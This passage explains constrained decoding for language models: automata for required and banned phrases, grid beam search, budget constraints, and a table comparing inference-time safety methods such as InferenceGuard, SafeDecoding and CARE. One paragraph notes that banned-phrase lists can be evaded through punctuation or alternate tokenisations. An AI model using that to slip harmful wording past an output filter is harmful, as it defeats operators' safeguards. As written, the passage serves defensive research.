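Required phrases need more memory. Papay and Klinger (2026) explain in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* that the automaton has to track which of them have already appeared. Two required words need four states: neither has appeared, only the first has, only the second has, or both have. Each additional word doubles the number of states, so ten words need 1,024. Conditional safety rules can increase the number of states in the same way. If a response that names a medicine must later include a warning, the automaton has to track whether that warning is still due. Ten independent rules of this kind could also need 1,024 states.

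Looking up a state takes almost no computation, but searching for a response that contains every required phrase can take a lot. One standard method keeps a separate beam for each state, so the number of model runs per token can double with each requirement. Grid beam search groups states by how many required tokens are missing, so the number of runs grows only linearly. Papay and Klinger found that, with this grouping, the search tends to add common words early and leave rare ones until the end. They corrected for this by adding an estimate of how improbable the missing words are, and the search then found more probable text. Bans don't need separate beams, because an ordinary decoder can mask the forbidden tokens.

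An automaton can also enforce a budget. If a response may contain at most three words from a list, four states track the count from zero to three, and the decoder blocks every listed word once the count reaches three. The count is a violation state with whole-number costs. This method satisfies an almost-sure constraint in a running program, because each token's cost is known in advance and the decoder can block every forbidden token.

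The guarantee covers exact token sequences, not meanings. "Very, very stupid" gets past the ban because of the comma, and the same words may have more than one tokenisation. An operator can ban these variants too, but no list of phrases covers every way to express an insult or a dangerous instruction.

### The methods compared

The costs below come from different models and hardware, so they indicate what each method spends computation on and don't rank the methods.

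| Method | What it stores | When it acts | Access and training | Typical cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferenceGuard | Remaining safety budget | After each 32-token block | Token probabilities, reward and cost models; optional critic needs activations and training | About 60 times the base model's time on Alpaca-7B (February 2025) | No over-budget responses under an ideal policy; none for the finite search |
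| Value-filtered decoding | No running total; predicts the ending from the prefix | At every token | Hidden states and a trained predictor; safe responses for calibration | Several candidate tokens per step | Calibrated limit on needless interventions; safety result requires exact values |
| CBF-LLM | Latest classifier score | At every token | Token probabilities and an existing classifier | About 1.2 times the base time at $\rho = 0$, 4.8 times at $\rho = 1$ | Score stays non-negative if it starts that way and an allowed token exists |
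| SafeDecoding | No safety history beyond the prefix | While choosing tokens | Both models' probabilities, a shared vocabulary and a safety-trained expert | A second model's computation while mixing | None on the harm of a response |
| ALIGNBEAM | Up to three candidate responses | First 6 to 20 tokens, then when the candidates are complete | Both models' probabilities; an existing safe model and judge, no new training | About twofold overhead with one candidate, fivefold with three | None on the harm of a response |
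| CARE | Withheld tokens and an earlier cache | When the guard model detects harm | Control of generation and an existing guard model; no new training for self-criticism | Guard checks and an average wait of 57 tokens with self-criticism | None; attempts can run out |
| Automaton for banned phrases | Longest partial match | Before a token that would complete a phrase | Token probabilities; no training | One table lookup and a mask per token | Listed token sequences never appear |
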